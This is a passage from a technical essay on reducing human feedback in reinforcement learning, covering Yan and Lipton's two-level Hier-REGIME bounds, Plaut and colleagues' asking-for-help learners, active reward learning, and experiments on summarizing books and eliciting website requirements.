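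Current-feedback matches what the learner will produce, but the labeller has to know how well the learner writes each kind of argument. Yan and Lipton consider this a sizable burden because the labeller must update this knowledge as the policies improve. The burden is smaller in Hier-REGIME, since the low-level policies no longer change once the plan stage begins. A labeller could read one sample of each of the 50 kinds of argument, 1,000 sentences in all, and then judge any number of plans. For larger tasks, Yan and Lipton suggest that an AI assistant could give the labeller this information. An assistant that overstated how well the learner writes would bring back some of the bias of idealized-feedback.

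Idealized-feedback spares the labeller this work. It may also suit a team that intends to keep training the low-level policies, since plan A will be better in the end. But "perfect" here means only the best goal-reaching policy available to the learner. If the labeller imagines an expert's statistical argument worth 20 points when the learner's best possible one is worth 16, the answers will favour statistical arguments too strongly, and low-level training cannot correct this.

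### Where the bias enters

The learner has to match each answer to a difference in features. Let xᵢ be the difference between the two plans in comparison i as the learned policies would write them, and xᵢ* the difference as perfect policies would. Under idealized-feedback, the labeller's answer depends on xᵢ*. The learner doesn't know the perfect policies, so it fits the answer to xᵢ. The resulting error in the predicted probability is

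$$b_i = \sigma(\langle x_i, \theta^{*} \rangle) - \sigma(\langle x_i^{*}, \theta^{*} \rangle).$$

In the example, bᵢ is about −0.83 after few labels and −0.11 after many. After few labels, the plan with the badly written argument wins 88% of the time. A model fitted to these results may therefore give clarity and evidence too little weight, or assign statistical arguments a value they don't have.

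The bias shrinks as the low-level policies improve. With an accurate simulator, each of them falls short of the best by at most about C₁/√N_l, where C₁ is a constant from REGIME's guarantee. A plan has H_h parts, so Yan and Lipton obtain

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_h} b_i^2 \;\le\; 4H_h^2 C_1^2 \, \frac{N_h}{N_l}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons of parts therefore halves the bound on the typical bias. Because each new comparison of plans has the same kind of error, adding more of them does not reduce it and only makes the learner more certain of a slightly wrong reward.

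### Four sources of loss

Theorem 2 divides the final policy's loss into four pieces. Invented figures for the essay show how they add up.

| Quantity | Value | Loss at this step | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, perfect writing | 160 | | |
| Best plan, learned writing | 155 | 5 | Imperfect low-level policies |
| The same, as the simulator predicts it | 153 | 2 | Simulator error on the best plan |
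| Chosen plan, as the simulator predicts it | 150 | 3 | Error in the fitted weights |
| Chosen plan, in reality | 149 | 1 | Simulator error on the chosen plan |

The simulated values in the table use the true weights, which the learner doesn't have. It selects the chosen plan because its fitted weights score that plan at least as highly as the best one. The 3-point loss therefore cannot exceed the fitted weights' error on the difference between the two plans. The plan stage keeps this error small by having people compare the plans whose differences in score are most uncertain.

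The low-level loss is at most about H_hC₁/√N_l. With current-feedback, the loss from the fitted weights shrinks as 1/√N_h. With idealized-feedback, the bias adds a term that Yan and Lipton bound by N_l^(−1/4). If the simulator is accurate enough and κ is large enough, the overall rates are:

- *Idealized-feedback:* N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2).
- *Current-feedback:* N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2).
- *Comparisons of parts alone, where these are sufficient:* N_l^(−1/2).

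### Splitting 10,000 comparisons

If a team can buy 10,000 comparisons in total and all the constants equal one, the best division and the resulting error are as follows.

| Feedback on plans | Comparisons of parts | Comparisons of plans | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized | 7,350 | 2,650 | 0.13 |
| Current | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.03 |
| None needed | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

For idealized-feedback, the comparisons of parts contribute 7,350^(−1/4) ≈ 0.108 to the error and the comparisons of plans contribute 2,650^(−1/2) ≈ 0.019. The exact division hardly matters, since an even split raises the total error only from 0.127 to 0.133. The fourth root has a much larger effect, since a team using idealized-feedback would need about 2.3 million comparisons to match the error of current-feedback.

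The errors in the table can't be read as points on an essay, because the constants are far from one. The calculation also counts every comparison equally, although comparing two arguments means reading 40 sentences and comparing two outlines means reading 20 entries. If the team counted comparisons by length instead, current-feedback would work best with about 1.6 plan comparisons for every comparison of parts.

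The fourth root itself appears to come from one loose step in the proof. Two things disturb the fitted weights: the random variation in people's answers, V, and the bias, b. Their combined effect is (V + b)ᵀM(V + b), where M is a matrix built from the features of the compared plans. Multiplying this out gives a cross term, 2VᵀMb, which Yan and Lipton bound using the full size of V. That size grows as √N_h. But the learner is fitting only d weights, so most of the variation in thousands of answers cancels out and has no effect on them. A standard inequality takes account of this:

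$$(V+b)^{\top}M(V+b) \;\le\; 2V^{\top}MV + 2b^{\top}Mb.$$

The proof already bounds both terms on the right, by amounts proportional to d/N_h and 1/N_l. Substituting these bounds gives idealized-feedback the rate N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2), the same as current-feedback. The error for idealized-feedback in the table would then fall from 0.13 to 0.03.

If this is right, current-feedback is better only in the constants. These could still differ a great deal, because the bound divides the bias by the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Even so, a team has much less theoretical reason to take on the harder form of labelling than the published rates suggest.

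### When comparisons of parts are enough

A team can skip the plan stage if the comparisons of parts measure every important difference between plans. For example, if relevance, evidence and clarity determine the whole reward, the learner can work out what 30 extra sentences of evidence in plan A are worth without asking anyone to compare plans. The team needs the plan stage if readers also value statistical arguments for being statistical and people compare only arguments of the same type, because those comparisons can't measure the value of the type itself.

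A learner can check whether it needs labels on plans before it collects any. The information matrix from the part stage shows how uncertain each difference between plans still is, and the simulator predicts those differences. If the largest uncertainty is small, plan comparisons are unnecessary. The check assumes that the feature list is complete.

Yan and Lipton advise against comparing plans when comparing their parts is sufficient, because comparisons of parts have no bias and give the faster rate. However, their algorithm leaves unclear when comparing parts is sufficient, because its search can pair a statistical argument with an anecdote, and Proposition 1 rules out such pairs.

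If the algorithm is allowed to request comparisons of such pairs, the plan stage is never strictly necessary for plans of equal length, because the part stage can measure each of the ten differences between their arguments. The errors in these measurements could all have the same sign, so the uncertainty about a pair of plans can be up to ten times the uncertainty about a pair of arguments, but it still shrinks as 1/√N_l.

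If people can't compare across goals, the search has to choose both policies from the same sub-problem. This should do little harm to the part stage, because choosing the best way to write an anecdote only requires comparing anecdotes with each other. The plan stage is then for finding out how much the goals are worth relative to one another.

### The weight on reaching goals

More labels do not remove every term in the published bound. Yan and Lipton bound each of the two simulator losses by an expression that includes

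$$\frac{H_h^2 H_l}{\kappa},$$

apart from a constant. This term allows for low-level policies that miss their goals, after which the simulator and reality may diverge. For the essay, H_h²H_l is 2,000, so κ = 400 gives 5 points. The proof's own constant of 8 raises this to 40 points, or 80 for the two losses together, out of a maximum of 200. The only way to reduce the term is to have labellers put still more weight on goals.

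The term may be even larger, because the appendix gives the goal a weight of κH_hH_l when bounding the chance of a miss, while the algorithm sets that weight to κ. With a weight of κ, the same argument yields a term H_hH_l times as large, or 1,000 points for the essay before the constant. To compensate, κ would have to be 200 times as high.

A different argument seems to make the term vanish. The published proof allows for a policy that almost always reaches its goal and yet earns up to H_l points more than the best policy that always does. But the constant C, which κ must exceed, already limits such gains. By definition, no policy can gain more than C times its chance of a miss. It follows that

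$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{loss in the sub-problem, bonus included}}{\kappa - C}.$$

The loss in the numerator tends to zero as people label more parts and the simulator improves, so the chance of a miss does too.

In the earlier example, a policy earns 2 extra points but misses its goal once in 1,000 attempts, and C is about 2,000. With κ = 4,000, the misses lower its average score by 4 points, leaving it 2 points below the best policy. The learner will reject this policy as soon as it can detect a 2-point difference. κ therefore needs to exceed C by a comfortable margin, but C may be unknown in advance.

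A heavy weight on goals also increases the number of labels in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for REGIME. That number contains the factor 1/α², which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for arguments worth up to 20 points. A 400-point bonus raises the largest possible gap to 420 points and the factor to more than 10³⁶⁴. The budget example doesn't show this increase because it sets the constants to one.

The real effect should be far milder, because a writer whose sentences always appear on the page can make sure that both arguments reach their goals. The bonus then cancels, and the comparison is as informative as before. If only one argument reaches its goal, the labeller's choice is certain in advance and gives no information about clarity or evidence.

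It might be simpler still to leave the bonus out of the labels. The learner knows the goal states and has a simulator, so it can calculate the probability that each policy reaches its goal. Labellers could judge only the quality of the writing, and the learner could add κ times that probability, much as Hier-UCB-VI does with ratings. The largest gap would then be 20 points again, and nobody would have to persuade labellers to care about goals to an unnatural degree. But κ would multiply any error in the simulator's estimate of the probability. The method also fails if only a person can tell whether an argument has reached its goal. The team would then have to ask that as a separate yes-or-no question.

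### Later work on two-level feedback

Yan and Lipton report no experiments, and no later work appears to test Hier-REGIME as a whole. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to parts of it.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, trained language models to write long reports one segment at a time. The outline was given, so their method corresponds to the part stage without a plan stage. For each segment, the model wrote eight candidate continuations of the same earlier text. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored each candidate from 0 to 5 on how well it matched the outline and fitted the text so far, and on how relevant it was to the question. Training favoured the candidates that scored above their group's average.

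The training signal starts from numerical scores, but subtracting the group's average removes any value that all the candidates for one segment share. Comparisons within a single goal lose the same information. This loss did no harm here because the model never had to choose between outlines.

The method raised the overall score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 35.85 to 38.84 and did better than training with one score for the whole report. Xu and colleagues also tried giving every segment credit for the sum of the segment scores, with more candidates to reduce the noise, but this worked less well than crediting each segment with its own score. The results support judging parts when the plan is fixed. However, the same AI judge supplied the training and final scores, although a second AI judge ranked the methods in the same order. All the judgements also came from a machine that can read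 a whole report, so the experiment did not involve the human limits that motivate Hier-REGIME.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) comes closer to using comparisons at several levels. It trains language-model agents on preferences between whole trajectories, between groups of related actions and between single steps, and reports better results than existing methods on three benchmarks of long tasks. The groups of actions resemble low-level pieces, but the method compares whole trajectories where Hier-REGIME compares plans. Under bounded feedback, people could not judge whole trajectories reliably.

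AI systems can also supply the comparisons of parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes *Motif*, a method in which a language model chooses which of two game situations better fits a described behaviour. *Motif* turns these choices into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model and trains an agent on it. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) instead derives rewards for both levels from people's written specifications. In a specification, people can state that one goal matters more than another, which comparisons within a goal leave out.

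The two-level learner that Jonsson and colleagues analyse already knows the rewards and needs no labels. They require the total difference between a low-level policy's final-state probabilities and those of the best policy to be at most twice the low-level policy's loss in score. When the best policy always reaches a single goal state, that difference is twice the probability of missing that state. In that case, by the bound above, a bonus that exceeds C by at least one point is enough to meet the condition.

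## Asking for human judgement only when it is needed

The designs in the last two sections use a fixed number of labels, and Hier-UCB-VI needs a rating for every argument in every essay. A system in everyday use may handle a long stream of cases, most of which no person will see. For each case, it has to decide whether to request human judgement.

Such a learner is judged by its regret over T cases and by its number of *queries*, the times it asks a person. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, likewise treat queries as something to minimise, separate from regret and computing time. Either number is easy to keep low if the other doesn't matter. If a learner never asks and loses half a point per case, its regret over a million cases is 500,000. A learner that always asks and copies the answer has no regret compared with the person it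 copies, but it makes a million queries and saves that person no work. Researchers therefore look for learners that keep both numbers sublinear in T, so that the average loss and the share of cases with a query both tend to zero.

### When one mistake can be final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose mistakes may be irreparable in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works, which is acceptable for trial essays but not for a surgical robot. The learner in this paper can instead ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current case. The mentor follows a fixed policy πᵐ, which may not be optimal.

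Suppose a program measures spots on X-rays and either refers each patient for a biopsy or sends them home. The input x is the width of the spot, and the mentor is a doctor. The *payoff* μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe in case t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T cases is the product of the payoffs, so the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

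A learner whose added risks have a sublinear sum can still have almost no chance of getting through every case, because that chance is the product of the chances for each case. Suppose the learner adds a risk of 1/√T in each of T cases, which is 1% when T is 10,000. The added risks sum to √T, which is sublinear, but the chance of getting through all 10,000 cases is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not only the average, to tend to zero as T grows.

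The learner never observes the payoffs, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Everything it knows comes from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in more than one case, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\left| \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \right| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar case x′ changes the risk by at most L times the distance between the two cases. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, treating a 3.0 mm spot as the doctor treated a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The assumption fails if the danger jumps sharply at 3 mm, unless the learner measures similarity in a way that puts those two spots far apart.

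### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections and chooses separately for each section which of two actions is safe. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges. An answer about one section gives no information about any other.

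For example, with a million cases, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. About 900,000 cases fall in these sections, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of those cases. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of getting through all the cases is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs many more sections than queries and many fewer sections than cases, which is possible whenever the number of queries is sublinear. With too many sections, such as a million, wrong guesses would do so little harm that even a learner that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe about 78% of the time.

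### Checking for a precedent

The mentor in this proof follows 10,000 unrelated rules. A positive result is possible when the learner knows a class of policies that is simple enough to learn and that contains the mentor's policy. The assumption that the class contains the mentor's policy is called *realizability*. In the X-ray example, the class could be all rules of the form "refer every spot wider than c".

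One measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of actions. It is 1 for the threshold rules, because no threshold refers the narrower of two spots and sends the wider one home. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few values. Without the second condition, somebody could keep choosing spots inside the range where the threshold might still lie, and the learner could be wrong every time. (A stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for that condition.)

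For each case, the learner does the following:

1. *Spot check.* With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. *Propose.* Otherwise it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, a standard method called Hedge, and notes what that policy would do.
3. *Look for a precedent.* It finds the most similar recorded case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is further away than a set cutoff, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
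4. *Act.* If the precedent is close enough, it takes the proposed action without asking.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 mm and the doctor has already sent home a patient with a 2.0 mm spot and referred one with a 4.0 mm spot. Four new patients arrive in the order below.

| Width of spot | Proposed action | Nearest precedent for that action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 mm | Send home | 2.0 mm | The program sends the patient home |
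| 3.1 mm | Refer | 4.0 mm | The program asks, and the doctor refers |
| 3.0 mm | Send home | 2.0 mm | The program asks, and the doctor refers |
| 3.2 mm | Refer | 3.1 mm | The program refers the patient |

The program queries the doctor about the 3.0 mm spot, despite the recent 3.1 mm case, because the doctor referred that patient and the program would not refer this one. By local generalization, an action with a precedent within 0.2 mm adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The precedents therefore limit the harm from each mistake, and Hedge limits the number of mistakes.

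If n numbers describe each input, the regret is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Both the regret and the share of cases with a query tend to zero as T grows, but much more slowly when n is large.

| Numbers per input (n) | Regret after a million cases | Share of cases with a query | Cases needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
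| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

The guarantee is therefore useful for a spot described by its width, but is of little use for an essay, which takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

### Asking less when decisions are regular

A stronger assumption about the expert can save far more queries. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) assumes that inputs with the same label form a convex region, meaning that anything on a straight line between two of them has that label too. Its cautious learner answers without asking the expert only when a new input lies inside the convex hull (the smallest convex region) containing past inputs with one label. In the X-ray example, the learner sends a patient home only if the spot's width is between the widths for two patients whom the doctor sent home.

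This learner is never wrong, so its regret is a fixed amount per call times the number of calls. Suppose the widths are evenly spread and the doctor sends half the patients home. After m patients with the same label, the next one with that label falls outside the known range with probability 2/(m + 1). The learner therefore makes about 53 calls in a million cases. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would make about 100,000 spot checks in the same million, because it must also work with mentors who are much less regular.

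In the talk *Learning with Minimal Human Feedback*, Proutiere (2026) motivates this approach with question answering and describes algorithms for low and high budgets. The cautious rule would work poorly for question answering on a low budget, because language models represent each question with hundreds of numbers. With 768 numbers per question, a convex hull has no volume until it contains 769 points, so the learner would need at least 769 examples of a label before it could use that label without asking a human.

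### One long run without restarts

An X-ray program's decisions don't affect which patient it sees next, but a software agent's actions can determine which situations it faces next, and some of those may be impossible to leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier result to one long run with no resets.

They illustrate the difficulty with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no learner can tell which is which. They compare the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start, so a learner that chooses wrongly at the first step falls T − 1 points behind. Some earlier definitions of regret compared the two only in the situations the learner had reached. Those definitions would count the learner as successful after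 a wrong choice, because its later actions can't change its reward.

The proof relies on the learner never observing a payoff. The learner behaves the same way for every payoff function, so the guarantee against catastrophe covers all suitable payoff functions at once. Some of these functions give the probability of moving into a given set of states, so the learner must visit much the same states as the mentor would and earn nearly the same reward.

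Both the regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1, this gives about 32,000 queries in a million steps, compared with 100,000 for the earlier algorithm. However, the bound on the added risk of catastrophe rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

The improved rate comes from making fuller use of realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's policies always agrees with the mentor. The 2024 algorithm relies on an analysis of Hedge in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), which bounds the regret with k random queries by a multiple of (T/k)². Under realizability, the number of mistakes grows only as T/k, up to logarithmic factors. If one case in ten is checked, T/k is 10, so the factor falls from 100 to 10.

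Plaut and colleagues say the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use because it takes too much computation and needs a perfect measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones. Recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

### Learning a reward once and for all

The learners in both papers by Plaut and colleagues never stop asking, though they ask less and less often. A learner can sometimes stop in *active reward learning*, where it chooses which rewards to ask about. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) have the learner explore without any rewards, as REGIME does. For each step of the task, the learner then picks visited state-action pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair on which the plausible reward models disagree most. People label all the chosen pairs "good" or "bad"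 in one batch, and the learner plans with rewards fitted to those labels.

A pair z is truly good if people approve of it with a probability f*(z) above ½. Kong and Yang assume realizability, which here means that f* is one of the learner's candidate models. They also assume a margin Δ, so that f*(z) is always more than Δ away from ½. Up to logarithms, the number of queries is then about

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim(\mathcal{F})^2}{\Delta^2},$$

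where dim(𝓕) measures the richness of the candidate models. For linear and logistic models it is roughly the number of features. With 200 steps, 10 features and labellers who are right at least 80% of the time, so that Δ is 0.3, this is about 220,000 queries.

The formula includes neither the number of episodes nor the target accuracy ε, because the learner only has to find out whether each approval probability is above or below ½. Once the plausible models differ by less than Δ everywhere, they all put the approval probability of every pair on the same side of ½, and more labels would change nothing. The learner still needs more episodes to learn how its actions change the state. Reducing the permitted loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes but no more labels. REGIME has no such stopping point, because it estimates a numerical reward, and more labels can always make that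 estimate more precise.

The number of queries depends on how clear-cut the judgements are. If labellers split 51 to 49 over a borderline sentence, Δ can't exceed 0.01, and the formula gives 200 million queries. In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, the learner came within 0.02 of the best policy after about 70 queries, versus about 200 for a learner that did not choose its queries.

Agreement among the candidate models is good evidence only if the true model is one of them. If no feature measures repetition, all the remaining models may agree that a repetitive sentence is good because it cites evidence, and the learner would stop asking about the sentences it misjudges. As with designed comparisons, a few randomly chosen questions would guard against this. Realizability means only that the learner can reproduce the person's judgements, not that those judgements are wise.

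### Asking when the candidates disagree

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to decide case by case whether to request a comparison. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference model that fits the answers so far. If the same action, such as writing a particular sentence, is best under all of them, the learner takes it without asking, even if the models differ on how much better it is than the alternatives. Otherwise, the learner asks an expert to compare two of the actions that might be best.

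If we ignore logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the number of queries is at most about min{T, d²/Δ²}. Here d is again the richness of the models, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, about 10,000 comparisons are enough, however many cases there are.

If the gap is tiny, the learner may have to keep asking. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any learner whose worst-case regret grows only as √T must, on some problems, ask in a constant share of all cases. With two actions and a million cases, this happens at a gap of about 0.0014. A team that could accept a loss of 0.01 per case could stop after roughly 10,000 comparisons, because by then the learner would have noticed any larger gap. The need to keep asking therefore comes partly from the very strict regret target.

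For tasks with many steps, a separate copy of AURORA runs for each step, which multiplies the number of queries by H, the number of steps. In each query, the expert says which of two actions would turn out better if the expert then completed the task. The learner can end up better than the expert, because a person may recognise the better of two sentences, for example, without being able to think of it.

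*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that a robot ask for corrections, up to a fixed number of times, when its learning stalls or gets worse rather than when it is uncertain. This may suit a robot that can try again, but when mistakes can't be undone, waiting for performance to drop means asking too late.

### Fewer questions about long outputs

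All these methods assume that the person can answer each question. They reduce how often people judge, but not how much people must read each time. Kong and Yang ask about one action at a time. If each action is a sentence of an essay, the state contains all the text so far, so a labeller who judges the sentence in context has to read about 100 sentences on average. The 220,000 queries in the example would then require people to read about 22 million sentences.

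Asking for ratings selectively, and only on short pieces, would reduce both how often people give ratings and how much they read for each one. But Hier-UCB-VI wouldn't save ratings by skipping them at random. If people rated a random tenth of the arguments, the low-level policies would still need as many ratings to reach a given quality, because they change only after a rated attempt. The learner would have to write ten times as many essays to collect those ratings. To save ratings, it has to choose the arguments whose ratings are most informative.

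To decide when to ask for a human judgement, the learner needs a range of plausible values for each argument's reward, based on features that different arguments share. It could skip asking about an argument when the range is narrower than some width w. Skipping ten arguments could then leave an error of up to 10w points per essay, so w has to shrink over time for regret to stay sublinear.

The optimistic estimates in Hier-UCB-VI would also need correcting, because they average the ratings from all past attempts. If people rate mainly the doubtful arguments, that average no longer describes the policy. The learner could give every argument a known chance of being rated and weight each rating by the inverse of that chance, so a rating that had a one-in-five chance counts five times. Plaut and colleagues use the same weighting in the proof of their 2025 result.

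Of the methods described here, that result comes closest to the combination. The mentor only answers questions about single steps of a run that may last a million steps. But the mentor still has to understand the current state, which takes n numbers to describe. If the state is the full text of an essay, n is so large that the learner would ask at almost every step. A short summary would reduce both the reading per question and the number of questions, if it keeps everything that could change the right answer.

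## Experiments with judging long outputs in parts

A learner that asks for help with a long text needs a short summary that leaves out nothing important. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to summarize whole novels, using judgements from people who did not have to read the books. The experiment is old for this field, but its labels came from people, whereas most later experiments of this kind get many or all of their labels from AI systems.

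### How a book becomes 220 small tasks

The books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program split each one into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary was left, usually after four levels. The model also saw summaries of the preceding text for context.

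Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries on coverage of the important points, accuracy and clarity. Wu and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the summarizer on its scores.

At the higher levels, labellers judged a summary only against the lower-level summaries it was based on, not against the book, so they did not penalize it for repeating an earlier mistake. This resembles Yan and Lipton's current-feedback, because the labellers judged work built on what the current low-level policy had written. But they did not have to imagine that writing, because the model finished the lower levels first.

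Wu and colleagues did not pass rewards between tasks either, so a passage summary received no extra reward for keeping a detail that became important 300 pages later. Yan and Lipton's bonus for reaching a goal state is meant to prevent this problem.

People labeled tasks at the lower levels first. In the early rounds, they judged only summaries of each book's opening passages. Next they also judged the first summary of summaries. In the last phase, the program picked a level at random and then a task at that level. About a third of the training tasks in that phase were to summarize passages, although such tasks make up about nine tenths of those in a book.

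Hier-REGIME also trains the parts before the plan, and the book experiment gives some support for this order. Labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Extra training on passages generally improved the ratings one level up, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this systematically.

### What the labels cost

The largest saving came from not having to read whole books.

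| Work | Time per labeller |
|---|---|
| Read a passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Write a summary of it | 4 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes |
| Read a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Write a summary of the book | over 1 hour |

Wu and colleagues estimate that summarizing a whole book takes a person more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the time it took to produce about 100,000 labels, people could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

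However, judging every piece would have saved almost no time. Reading 200 passages and comparing one pair of summaries for each takes 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, roughly as long as reading the book. The method saved time because people judged a sample of the pieces and the model generalised to the rest. Hier-UCB-VI needs a rating for every piece of every output, so it would not save that time in this setting.

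Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage in one sitting, which spread the reading time over three comparisons. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes in total. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation ratings, similarly found that annotators worked faster when they saw two translations side by side instead of one. Showing three or four brought no further gain in speed, but three gave the best combination of speed and consistent ratings.

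### How good the book summaries were

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. They rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7 and agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries of whole books scored well below its work on any of the separate tasks.

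Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to errors that build up from level to level. If each level kept 80% of the important facts, only 41% would survive four levels. In Yan and Lipton's theorem, losses add rather than multiply. We cannot tell from the ratings which description fits better, because 200 small losses could also ruin a summary if they only added up. The theorem's conditions also did not hold, because nobody checked that each summary kept what the next level would need.

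Some of the errors show what a judge of one piece cannot see:

- *Missing context.* In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he proposed marriage.
- *Late importance.* In a mystery, a detail can look trivial until a later chapter explains it.
- *Scattered evidence.* Small signs of growing love or resentment can each be too minor for a chapter summary, even when together they form a main theme.
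- *Missing the point.* One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

Labellers also reported that the model often confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Some of these mistakes are probably due to the model, a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and a current model would make fewer of them. But a labeller who reads only one passage would still have trouble noticing the first three kinds of mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers consult the original book when the summaries confuse them, which would restore some context but require more reading.

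Labels on the higher levels added little. A model trained only on the start of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last version trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect noisy comparisons at the higher levels and poor tuning, but they couldn't rule out a programming error.

In Yan and Lipton's model, comparisons of parts are enough if they measure everything that matters in the whole. Summarizing a passage and summarizing ten summaries are similar tasks, so the result is consistent with that claim. It provides less evidence about tasks where planning the whole requires a different skill from producing the parts.

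### Asking people to choose the parts

In the book experiment, a fixed program divided the task. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), users instead make many small decisions about what they want before an AI system builds it. Yan and Lipton assume that people supply the goals in advance, and this method is one way to find out what those goals are.

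The task was to write the requirements for a website from a short request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system works as follows:

1. It divides the request into a tree of topics, starting with five main ones, such as core functions and user experience.
2. At each end point of the tree, it asks the user to select or rank a few options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
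3. It summarises the answers, adds them to a running record and revises the rest of the tree to match.
4. When no topics are left, a language model writes the requirements from the record.

One question asked a user to rank the aims of a university website, such as helping visitors find information or attracting good applicants. This compares goals with one another, so Yan and Lipton's counterexample does not apply.

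Zhou and colleagues had language models write detailed requirements for real websites and treated these as what the user wanted. They scored each new document by the share of those requirements it met, as judged by another model. In the main test of 37 websites, a language model that could see the requirements played the user.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
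|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The tree did best with all three models, but the margin varies a lot. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the tree's gain over free conversation with Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the tree's gain is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

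Further tests on the first two topics suggest that the running record helped more than the closed-question format. For core functions, closed questions alone raised the score by 4.7%. When the tree and its record were added, the gain was 11.7%, even with a weaker model updating them.

These results depend heavily on the simulated user. Two human annotators gave the same answer to 72.2% of a set of test questions, and Zhou and colleagues found that the simulator matched 67.7% of those shared answers. The simulator also had a complete description of the desired website, whereas a real user may have no settled opinion about many of the options.

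The only test of the full process with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten websites. The score rose as this person answered more questions, but one user is too few to tell how well the method works for other people. In one published exchange, about a tool for monitoring website speed, the user accepted the recommended option for two of three questions. The final document omitted the programming interface and command-line tool that were in the target requirements. Accepting a default takes little effort, but it may reveal as little about what a person wants as an inattentive comparison does.

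Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model to avoid "don't care" answers. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, this raised the average score from 61.6% to 62.9%, and adding rewards based on the target requirements raised it to 65.9%. The simulated user's reactions were therefore useful but much less informative than checks against the target. A user may also be interested in a question about something unimportant.

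### Comparing answers that begin the same way

Labellers can also read less if two outputs share a beginning. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, had a language model write answers as a branching tree, so two answers might share their first few sentences and then differ. The evaluator sees the shared beginning as context and judges only the continuations. If the reward is a sum over sentences, the shared part cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the label depends only on the continuations.

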